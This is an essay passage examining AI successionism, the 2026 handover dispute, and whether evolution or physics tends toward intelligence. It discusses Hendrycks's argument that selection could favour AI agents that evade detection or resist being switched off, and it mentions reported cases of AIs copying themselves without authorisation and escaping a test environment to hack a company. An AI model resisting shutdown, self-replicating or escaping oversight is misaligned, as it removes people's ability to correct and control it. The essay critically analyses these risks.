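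By Sutton's own test, today's AI belongs to the old stage, because anyone with the file can copy a neural network perfectly, but its makers understand only part of how it works. He might agree, since he regards the enthusiasm for language models as a bandwagon. Another difficulty is that the earlier stages in his history didn't replace one another. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and the Earth remained after life appeared on it. If the pattern held, humans would still be around after designed minds arrived.

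### When, how and with what values

Even if Sutton is right that AI will take over eventually, that could happen in 2035 or the year 3000, and people would still have most of the important decisions to make. In the same way, people who know they will die eventually still have reason to look both ways before crossing the road.

The date of a handover matters a great deal to humans. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, a century's delay would let 13 billion more people be born into a world that humans run. The delay hardly matters from the universe's point of view, which Sutton suggests taking. If the successors could flourish for ten billion years, waiting a century would shorten that time by a hundred-millionth. If people used the century to make a good outcome one percentage point more likely, the gain would be a million times the loss. Someone who cares about the cosmic future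 should therefore be in less of a hurry than someone who wants a cure for his own illness.

The succession could also happen in different ways: through a war, a swift and painless killing like the one Moravec described, or a long decline in births that nobody forced. Sutton wants it to be peaceful. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his ideal of "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told another Shanghai audience that some organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

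This political advice is in tension with his forecast. The first of his four steps is that nobody is in overall control, and he urges people to keep it that way. He would only need to argue against central control if it were possible, and in that case whether succession happens depends partly on whether people listen to him.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has also questioned whether an AI's goals should always match human goals. This is reasonable when applied to details, since few parents want children who share all their opinions. But two AIs could be equally good at gaining power and treat people very differently, and nothing in the four steps favours the kinder one. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. That choice will affect how people feel,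 but the AIs' behaviour may depend on how developers train them.

In his abstract, Sutton says that if AI is the inevitable next step, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is useful when facing anything inevitable, even something bad, but pride makes sense only if the thing is good, and being inevitable doesn't make it good.

### Faggella's conditions

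Dan Faggella asks more of a successor than Page or Sutton does. At his New York symposium in September 2025, he told the audience they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask the cosmic questions instead. He asks why people shouldn't let AI carry consciousness forward if it could take it much further than humanity can, with kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine.

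In his essays, Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls this continual development autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A machine that conquered the galaxy but felt nothing would not qualify, and neither would one that sat in unchanging bliss.

These conditions are better than an appeal to intelligence alone, but nobody has a reliable way to check the first. By Faggella's own reasoning, a mistake would put out the flame for good, so he has a strong reason to wait until the first condition can be checked. He reaches a similar conclusion and has called for international coordination to keep a race between companies from producing an unworthy successor.

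His image of humanity as a torch also undermines his argument, because one torch can light another without going out. A successor that wanted a lot of energy would gain little by removing people. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so a civilisation in space could leave the planet alone and give up almost no energy.

Faggella wants an AI to which people would gladly give up control, which raises the question of who gets to judge. His audience applauded loudly, but Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, thinks the average person would find the group's answers repugnant. Faggella's standard is very demanding if the successor has to satisfy everyone it will govern, but the rest of humanity might reasonably object if it has to satisfy only the people in that room.

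### Musk's bootloader

Musk used to dread the future that Page looked forward to. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it seemed increasingly probable they were. Teslo traces Musk's interest in AI to a wish to fight Page's successionism. But in his post of October 2026, Musk called the bootloader's work "a great success condition".

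Readers disagree about how much Musk changed his mind. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, takes him to mean that being a bootloader would be a good fate for humanity. Teslo takes the milder view that he has only accepted the possibility. A defender could point out that a success condition is a test of whether something worked, and that parents can count a child's independence as a success without intending their own deaths to follow. Musk has also backed technology that would link brains to computers so that humans keep an advantage. His comparison of future humans to pet Labradors also suggests that they would survive, though without a say in what happens to them.

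Taken together, his remarks are at least as consistent with humans surviving without control as with human extinction. Still, people value a bootloader only for what it loads, which is why he found the idea so bleak in 2014.

### How common these views are

Samuel got into the symposium on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She met staff from AI companies and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Some guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep an upgraded version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether. Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential.

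Her report shows that the view has supporters in important places, but it describes a group of invited guests, so it can't show how many supporters there are. Teslo doubts that successionism is common, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay. Handover seems to be much more popular. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, and that the share inside AI companies is higher.

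That is one newcomer's impression, but Williams (2026) has a similar one. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams calls handover mainstream among effective altruists and extremely unpopular with the general public, and urges humanists to take over the fight from a movement that Williams thinks has grown too close to the AI companies. A survey would have to ask separately who expects AI to take control, who would accept it and who wants it. The silent consensus that Ball describes is only a shared forecast, so a survey that combined these questions would wrongly count a great many people as successionists.

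### The handover dispute of 2026

The argument that reached the newspapers in November 2026 was about handing control to AI with humans still alive. Scott Alexander had written an essay defending handover and describing several forms it could take. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series on the subject, lists five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Some of the names come from politics. A night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone, and Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, stepping in when elected governments strayed. The names suggest a range from an AI that rarely interferes to one that decides everything.

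Alexander seems to favour the last, provided people had first satisfied themselves that the AI was fully aligned. Teslo replied on 11 November, asking how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by a kindly AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and such rule was much better than everyone dying.

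The venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a wider audience on 16 November. Anthropic went public a few days later, and on 25 November Axios published Mills's report on support for handover among Anthropic's staff. Mills also described an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Rivals had already begun to distance themselves from the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

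Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software without supervision is clearly desirable in many cases. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also suggested AI may need limits on how far it can improve itself, and notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

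Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Distributing resources is much closer to governing than driving a car is, so his distinction between decisions to hand over and decisions to keep becomes unclear where it matters most. But he presented that economy as one possibility, and describing it doesn't mean he wants it.

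Williams doubts the denial partly because other leaders at Anthropic have, in his view, made much more explicit statements. Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also doubts plans for keeping control, including one from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use monitoring and well-behaved AIs to stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz likes the proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

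Almost nobody in this dispute appeals to the destiny of the universe. The employees whom Mills describes think AI would make better decisions. Alexander relies on the AI being good as well as capable, as do people who would hand over to AIs that had first reflected on morality. Teslo's acquaintance thinks the alternative is worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argues from competition that organisations that bet on machines have done best for decades, so organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines. The clearest appeal to a cosmic order comes from an opponent of handover, Maryland governor Wes Moore, who cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

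The argument from competence is strongest for single tasks. People can compare self-driving cars with human drivers over millions of journeys, and can take the cars off the road if their record gets worse. They have no such sample of civilisations under AI and human rule to compare, and after a permanent handover they couldn't act on the results anyway. A good record at driving, or even at running a ministry, is a reason to delegate more while keeping the power to reverse the decision.

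Alexander's version depends on the AI being "fully aligned". Many people want a say in how they live, and an AI that did what people want would presumably leave them one. His godlike ruler might therefore exercise fairly little control. If it overruled people on this point for their own good, they would have reason to question whether it was fully aligned.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why such ideas catch on among the people who build AI. Many developers believe that they are good people doing important work, but also that their work might kill everyone. Holding both beliefs causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and a story that removes the conflict will spread whether or not it is true. In the ideal story, developers are heroes on the right side of history and the future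 will be good. Successionism fits this description because it treats the end of humanity as part of the developers' achievement.

Kulveit thinks chatbots may also help spread successionism. Some of them claim to be conscious and talk about cosmic evolution and partnership between humans and AI, and users who become attached to them pass these ideas on. He adds that believing in successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or build things, so its usefulness can't explain its popularity. He thinks questions about ultimate value and the far future are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer.

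The theory explains the spread of successionism better than its origin. Moravec worked out his views when few people thought AI dangerous, so he had little guilt to relieve. Some readers also objected that people who fear AI may have a flattering motive too, since they may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. If such a motive were enough to dismiss a belief, we would have to dismiss both views.

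Sutton's four-step argument would be no better or worse if he had devised it to comfort himself. But why people believe something does affect how much their believing it counts as evidence. Suppose 30% of developers would become successionists if the view were correct, because they had reasoned well, and 30% would if it were mistaken, because it comforted them. Finding that 30% of developers were successionists would then be no evidence either way. Teslo argues that outsiders should take these views seriously because the people closest to the technology hold them. That makes sense for forecasts of what the machines will be able to do. But insiders have no special expertise on whether humanity should make way for the machines, and they have a strong reason to want a particular answer.

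### Torres's complaint about the label

Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it makes the wish to replace humanity look like the eccentricity of a few people. Torres thinks many of successionism's loudest critics in Silicon Valley also want a world in which ordinary people have no future, but with transformed posthumans in charge rather than separate machines. Torres groups these outlooks under TESCREAL, an acronym coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority) and several related movements. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes plans for an institute to warn newly elected members of Congress about these movements.

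The way some of these writers use the word "human" is evidence for the charge. In a well-known paper on longtermism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use it to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under that definition, a person can sincerely promise to prevent human extinction and still be content for every member of our species to die out, as long as suitable heirs remain. Such a promise is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which meaning they intend.

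But a broad definition doesn't prove a wish to replace anyone. Greaves and MacAskill may only want to avoid claiming that our remote descendants would stop mattering if they became a new species, and they seem right to avoid it. Choosing to change over thousands of years, with nobody pushed aside, is very different from having rulers decide that your kind is obsolete. Torres's charge is strongest against those who expect ordinary humans to disappear within a lifetime or two and have no plan for anyone who would rather stay as they are.

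## Does evolution tend towards intelligence?

The oldest cellular fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and for the first five-sixths of the time since then, nearly all life consisted of single cells. Simple animals appeared next, followed by fish, reptiles, mammals and humans. Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton all rely on some version of this story, and Kurzweil's chart of milestones plots it as a straight line.

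The order of events is right, and natural selection seems to explain it. A cleverer animal should find more food and escape more predators, and its rivals must then become cleverer too. Victorian thinkers such as Herbert Spencer believed that progress was the general rule. Even Darwin, whose theory explains only how populations adapt to their surroundings, wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection".

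In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argues that this story depends on picking out the most complex animal of each period and ignoring everything else alive at the time. The usual sequence from trilobite to human, he points out, isn't a line of descent. A list of the tallest building in each century would also show a steady rise, but it wouldn't show whether ordinary houses had got taller.

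### A walk away from a wall

Gould developed his alternative in *Full House* (1996), sold in Britain as *Life's Grandeur*. Chemistry and physics limit how simple a living thing can be, and life began close to that limit, which he calls the left wall. A lineage that starts there can move far only towards greater complexity. Even if gains and losses of complexity are equally common everywhere else, life will spread away from the wall and eventually include a few very complex creatures. This is a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which gains are consistently more common than losses.

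A random walk shows how large a passive trend can be. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall and each moves one step up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the wall can only step up. After *n* steps, their average distance from the wall is about √(2*n*/π).

| | 100 steps, no bias | 10,000 steps, no bias | 10,000 steps, 51% of them upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the wall | 8 | 80 | 225 |
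| Furthest of 1,000 lineages | 34 | 340 | 530 |
| Commonest position | Beside the wall | Beside the wall | About 220 steps out |

Without any bias, both the average and the record rise tenfold between the first column and the second, so a rising record is not evidence of an upward bias. Even a record that rises faster and faster might not be evidence of one. If each step changes a lineage's complexity by 1%, the leader is about 30 times as complex as its ancestor after 10,000 steps and nearly 900 times as complex after 40,000. A bias would change how many lineages are near the wall, and the last column has almost none there.

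Many organisms on Earth occupy that region. Gould notes that bacteria live in more environments and use more kinds of chemistry than any other group, and that one person's gut holds more *E. coli* cells than there have ever been people. Many lineages have also become simpler, especially parasites. A tapeworm, for example, has no gut because its host digests its food. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), Gould remarks that if there is a drive towards complexity, it took a long time to produce complex life.

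*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* objects that in Gould's account, organisms wander into complexity instead of evolving it by natural selection. But natural selection can cause the individual changes in a random walk. It can build eyes in one lineage and remove them in another, as it did in cave fish. The model only requires gains and losses in complexity to roughly balance across many lineages.

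Gould also thinks that humans were a fluke. He lists four events that could have gone differently, including the survival of the first animals with a rudimentary backbone and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The random walk doesn't support this separate claim. In practically every run of the 1,000 lineages, some get more than 250 steps from the wall, though different ones each time. A passive trend can make very complex life almost certain without making any particular species likely.

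### McShea's tests

Passive and driven trends can produce the same record, so in 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea set out three tests to tell them apart.

| Test | Passive trend | Driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the simplest members of a group | They stay about as simple as before | They grow more complex or disappear |
| Compare ancestors with their descendants | Gains and losses are equally common | Gains are more common |
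| Look at a subgroup far from the wall | Its members spread evenly in both directions | It has a long tail towards complexity, like the whole group |

The second test works only for lineages far from the wall, since those beside it can only move up. It also needs a lot of data. In 100 pairs of ancestor and descendant, 55 gains would be weak evidence of a bias, because 100 coin tosses give at least 55 heads about 18% of the time. Seventy gains would be strong evidence.

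The third test measures how lopsided the whole group is and where the lopsidedness comes from. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* divides it into differences between subgroups, lopsidedness within them, and differences in how widely each subgroup varies. If a large share of the lopsidedness comes from within the subgroups, that suggests a driven trend.

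Backbones suit these tests because their complexity is fairly easy to measure. A fish's vertebrae are mostly alike, while a mammal's differ between neck, chest and lower back. According to Gould, McShea's study of mammal backbones found no bias towards complexity, and neither did George Boyajian's study of the wrinkled seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid.

Later work has complicated this. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examines the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. It rejects Gould's random walk, even after allowing for gaps in the fossil record, but also rejects a steady long-term push. In the models that fit best, complexity hovers around one level and then shifts to another. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applies McShea's tests to the genomes of a group of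 bacteria and reports a driven trend towards greater complexity, although bacteria were Gould's prime example of life that stays simple.

A trend can also arise without any bias inside lineages, if complex species split into new species more often or die out less often than simple ones. *Approaches to Macroevolution* counts this as an active trend, though it doesn't meet McShea's definition of a driven one. So Gould was too quick to expect passive trends everywhere. But driven trends are confined to particular groups and traits, and backbones and bacterial genomes are not measures of intelligence.

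### The same solutions again and again

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, worked on the Cambrian fossils that Gould made famous and came to nearly the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argues that only a few designs work well, so evolution repeatedly produces them. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, and bats and toothed whales separately evolved sonar. He thinks that if our ancestors had died out, something much like us would have evolved from another lineage.

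His best evidence is that large brains evolved independently several times. Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses all have unusually large brains for their kind. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived more than 300 million years ago and had a very small brain, yet crows in New Caledonia make hooked tools. The maximum brain size on Earth has also increased over time, and the sperm whale now has the largest brain, at about eight kilograms.

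Supporters of a tendency can also point to the major transitions described by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that these were a few events that increased complexity and changed how life stores and passes on information. For example, separate cells joined into bodies, and humans acquired language. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, find five such transitions in animal nervous systems. They suggest that selection for efficient or robust wiring changed how brains compute, which made new kinds of thinking possible. On this account, earlier changes made intelligence possible even though evolution was not directed towards it.

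This evidence makes it hard to argue that large brains are a fluke. But every animal on Conway Morris's list inherited nerve cells, so the repeated cases show what tends to happen once a lineage has a nervous system. Plants, fungi and bacteria never evolved nervous systems. The transitions also happened in a few lineages while the others carried on as before. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time.

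Technology is also much rarer than cleverness. Some dolphins have had very large brains for about 15 million years, but only humans have learned to smelt metal. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver treats isolated continents as separate experiments in evolution. Australia and South America were each cut off for tens of millions of years from the lands where humans evolved, and neither produced a technological species.

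### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time humans took to evolve is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime, though the two have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, it should have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that Earth was lucky. Even if such luck is very rare, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had it, because only intelligent beings can wonder about the question.

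Carter supposed that intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the time available. Candidates include the origin of life, complex cells and language. On the few planets where all *n* steps happen, the last one comes on average when *n*/(*n* + 1) of the available time has passed. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the brightening Sun may make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in another billion. Humans therefore appeared about 0.82 of the way through, which fits four or five hard steps. If there were five, and each took 50 billion years on average, only about one planet in eight million would complete them in time.

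Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues challenge this in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They argue that the supposed steps may have been delayed by environmental conditions rather than by their improbability. For example, large animals need plenty of oxygen, and the air held too little for most of Earth's history. A step may also look unique only because other lineages that took it have died out, or because the first to take it prevented others from doing so. In that case, humans appeared reasonably soon after the planet could support them, and Carter's coincidence is no longer a sign of extraordinary luck.

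The reassessment makes it more credible that intelligence is common on planets like ours. It doesn't explain why no isolated continent produced a second technological species. Those continents had oxygen and no humans to interfere, though tens of millions of years may be too short. The reassessment also doesn't show that evolution pulls towards intelligence, because a planet with oxygen and enough time might produce clever animals by passive spread alone.

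### Does intelligence last?

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that humans have not existed long enough to establish the usual assumption among believers in the trend, that intelligence is a great evolutionary success. Our species is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, without anything resembling general intelligence. Bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, and humans contain only a tiny fraction of that.

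The comparison of ages is unfair because Klotz compares one species with whole groups. No single species of horseshoe crab has lived for 450 million years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and by that standard humans are young but not unusual. If we compare whole groups instead, humans belong to the vertebrates, which are older than horseshoe crabs.

Klotz next looks at mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew mainly afterwards, when the dinosaurs had left room for them. This counts against the idea that moderately clever animals are hard to wipe out. But Klotz concedes that no species with human-level intelligence has been through such an event. Humans might be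 able to prevent an impact, since in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

There is also evidence from living animals. Klotz cites research in which birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, and other research in which large-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction. Both findings can be true, because a big brain helps the individual survive but also means longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, so the species recovers slowly from losses. However, the main threat to large mammals today is people, so the mammal finding may reflect the danger of breeding slowly near humans rather than a danger of intelligence itself.

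Klotz's boldest claim is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons, and Klotz suspects that any intelligent species would follow the same course. But simpler animals can also ruin themselves. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. Their numbers reached about 6,000, they ate most of the lichen, and within three years only 42 were left. The difference is that humans can endanger themselves everywhere at once, not just on one island.

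Klotz expects even a well-aligned AI to inherit this danger, since any mind powerful enough to reshape its surroundings can do so in ways it didn't foresee. This is a useful warning for successionists who want intelligence to last for billions of years, but it rests on a single example, and Klotz presents it as an open question. It also doesn't apply to someone who values understanding or happiness for its own sake, since either can be worth having even if it doesn't last.

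### Selection without progress

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution may well favour machines over people and sees this as a reason to intervene. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without DNA, because they differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and the more successful designs spread.

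"Successful" here means only that a design gets copied. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent merely to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Over many generations, such competition would produce AIs that behave selfishly, whether or not anyone intended it.

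Animals evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people from AIs. Animals return favours, but people might end up with nothing to offer in return, like Moravec's retired humans. Animals also help their relatives when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but the argument still holds because humans and AIs aren't related at all. AIs would have far more reason to favour one another than to favour people.

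Hendrycks accuses Page, Sutton and Schmidhuber of "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". Evolution gave people a craving for sugar that now makes them ill, and a suspicion of outsiders. AIs would fare no better under it. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years developing claws, shells and poisons against one another, often without ending up any better off, and AIs could get stuck in similar contests. Anyone who cares about AI successors should therefore want to restrain the selection that produces them. Hendrycks adds that, on a cosmic scale, we would lose almost nothing by delaying.

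The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is his forecast. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders decided which dogs had puppies, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. One would expect selfishness from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. AI developers also redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from rivals, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies will want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that escaped and copied themselves freely would be very dangerous.

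This dispute continued in 2026, with Szathmáry, one of the two biologists who proposed the major transitions, among those warning of the danger. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AIs could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. After Boudry called the threat overstated, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the same three, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex AI behaves, as with de Garis's evolved circuits. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation.

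Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders couldn't see genes either, and that today's AIs have no drives of their own. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Some of his readers weren't reassured and pointed to the AI agents that had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. That incident shows that developers can lose control of their systems, but it isn't yet evolution in the wild, which would need many generations of competing copies.

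Boudry is right about the present, but dog breeding is less comforting than he suggests. Breeders chose pugs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. If developers keep the AIs that users like best, they may get AIs that are good at seeming helpful, which is one of the traits Hendrycks fears.

Neither view gives the trend argument much support. If Hendrycks is right, selection would produce successors that are mainly good at spreading. On Boudry and Friederich's view, the character of AI depends on what people choose to build, and no natural tendency will make it good.

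### From animals to machines

The biological record supports the claims that the most complex living things have become more complex, that some groups have shown driven trends in some traits, and that large brains have evolved several times. It doesn't support the broader claim that life as a whole tends towards intelligence. Whether a technological species was likely to appear sooner or later is still an open question.

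The rise of AI doesn't depend on any of these claims. Engineers try to make AI more capable, so its rise is a driven trend if anything is, but the pressure comes from customers, investors and governments. That pressure would be just as strong if brains had evolved only once, and a new law or a change in people's tastes could weaken it. Simple forms persist here too, as factories make billions of cheap chips every year for kettles, toys and car doors, far outnumbering the chips that run advanced AI.

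Biology would become a better guide if machines began to copy themselves without human control. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer with copies of an 80-instruction program that did nothing but reproduce, sometimes with errors. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the copying code and used their neighbours' instead.

Unlike Ray's programs, AIs that competed to copy themselves might have minds, which they could lose over generations. Selection would preserve their intelligence only while it helped them spread. That could be a very long time among rivals trying to outwit one another. But where fast copying mattered more, the descendants of a highly intelligent machine could become more like computer viruses.

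## Does physics favour intelligent life?

Biology shows no general tendency towards intelligence, but physics still might. Effective accelerationism relies on that possibility. It takes its central idea from Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT, who argued in 2013 that a flow of energy can push matter into lifelike arrangements. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) quotes him as saying that the existence of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". His theory builds on the second law of thermodynamics, which life seems at first sight to break.

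### Why the second law allows life

Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half. There are about 10^30 ways to distribute them. Only one has them all on the left, while about 10^29 split them exactly evenly. Gas released on the left spreads out because nearly every possible arrangement is spread out.

Entropy measures the number of such arrangements on a logarithmic scale. Its formula is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of arrangements and *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is a very small number. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. Strictly speaking, a noticeable fall is possible but so unlikely that nobody will ever see one.

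The second law of thermodynamics applies to total entropy, so one part of a system can become more orderly if entropy rises at least as much elsewhere. Water loses entropy when it freezes, because its molecules line up in a crystal. A kilogram of water at 0°C gives off about 334,000 joules of heat as it freezes. Dividing heat by absolute temperature gives the change in entropy, so the water loses 1,223 joules per kelvin. If the heat goes into air at −10°C, the air gains 1,269 joules per kelvin, because the same heat adds more entropy to something colder. Total entropy therefore rises by 46 joules per kelvin as the ice forms.

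*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) explains that living things draw free energy from their surroundings, and that the entropy they add there outweighs the order they build up inside. This is possible on Earth because the planet takes in sunlight and sends the energy back into space as infrared radiation, which has about twenty times as much entropy. Building and maintaining forests and brains requires a small part of that increase. But bare rock also turns sunlight into infrared, so a lifeless planet is equally consistent with the second law.

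### England's formula

England wanted to know which outcomes are likely when something keeps supplying energy. He started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks had derived in 1999. Take one exact path that a group of particles could follow, and compare it with the same path in reverse, like a film run backwards. If the forward path releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, then:

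probability of the forward path / probability of the reverse path = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

At room temperature *kT* is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. A process that releases only ten times that much heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The relation holds even when an outside force, called the drive, pushes the particles, as long as the drive also runs backwards in the reverse process.

Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reverse. England added up all the paths from a starting state to an outcome *j*, did the same for another outcome *k*, and divided one by the other. The formula he published in 2015 has three factors:

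*P*(*j*) / *P*(*k*) = e^(−(*E*ⱼ − *E*ₖ)/*kT*) × *R*(*j*)/*R*(*k*) × *A*(*k*)/*A*(*j*)

| Factor | What the symbols mean | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | *E* is the energy of an outcome | The one with less energy, as in a system without a drive |
| Kinetic accessibility | *R* is the chance of getting back from the outcome to the start in the same time, with the drive reversed | The one with lower barriers between it and the start |
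| Dissipated work | *A* is the average of e^(−*W*/*kT*) over all paths to the outcome, where *W* is the work the drive does | The one whose paths reliably absorb a lot of work |

The last factor, absorbed work, is the new one. It works like shaking an egg box with a marble in it. A strong jolt can throw the marble over a ridge into the next hollow, and if it then rattles to a stop, it has lost the energy it would need to get back. Likewise, changes that absorb a lot of energy and then shed it as heat are hard to undo, so they accumulate, and the system may end up looking as if somebody had designed it for that particular drive. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

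The effect can be large. Suppose two outcomes have the same energy and are equally accessible, but every path to the first absorbs 5*kT* of work and every path to the second absorbs 2*kT*. The first outcome is then e^3, or about 20, times as likely. But the work absorbed has to be consistent from path to path. If half the paths to the first outcome absorbed 10*kT* and the other half absorbed nothing, the average work would still be 5*kT*, yet the first outcome would be only about a quarter as likely as the second.

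The weakest part is the assumption that the outcomes are equally accessible. Releasing more heat makes a path harder to reverse, so *R* may well be smaller for the very outcomes that the work factor favours. If returning from the first outcome were 20 times less likely, the two effects would cancel out. A referee quoted by Marsh similarly argues that the theory shows that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not that it is more likely than a different path from the same start.

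England answers that a system of many particles has so many possible arrangements that a great many should be equally accessible, and dissipation would then determine which of them arise. He presented this as a speculative hypothesis that researchers would have to test system by system. Nobody can calculate the accessibility factor for anything as complicated as a pond, so the formula can't predict whether life will appear there.

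### What the simulations found

Two simulations from England's group, both published in July 2017, tested the idea in simple cases. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated particles that jostled at random, reacted with one another and were pushed at a regular rhythm. The particles formed and broke bonds until some of their structures resonated with the rhythm. These structures absorbed more work, which helped stabilise them.

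Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, made the energy harder to get. They simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals in which outside energy sources strongly boosted reactions only at rare combinations of concentrations. The starting concentrations, reaction rates and rules for the boosts were all random. Many runs settled into equilibrium, but the mixture reached rare states of extreme forcing four times as often as expected. In those runs, the boost it received was in the top 1% of possible outcomes.

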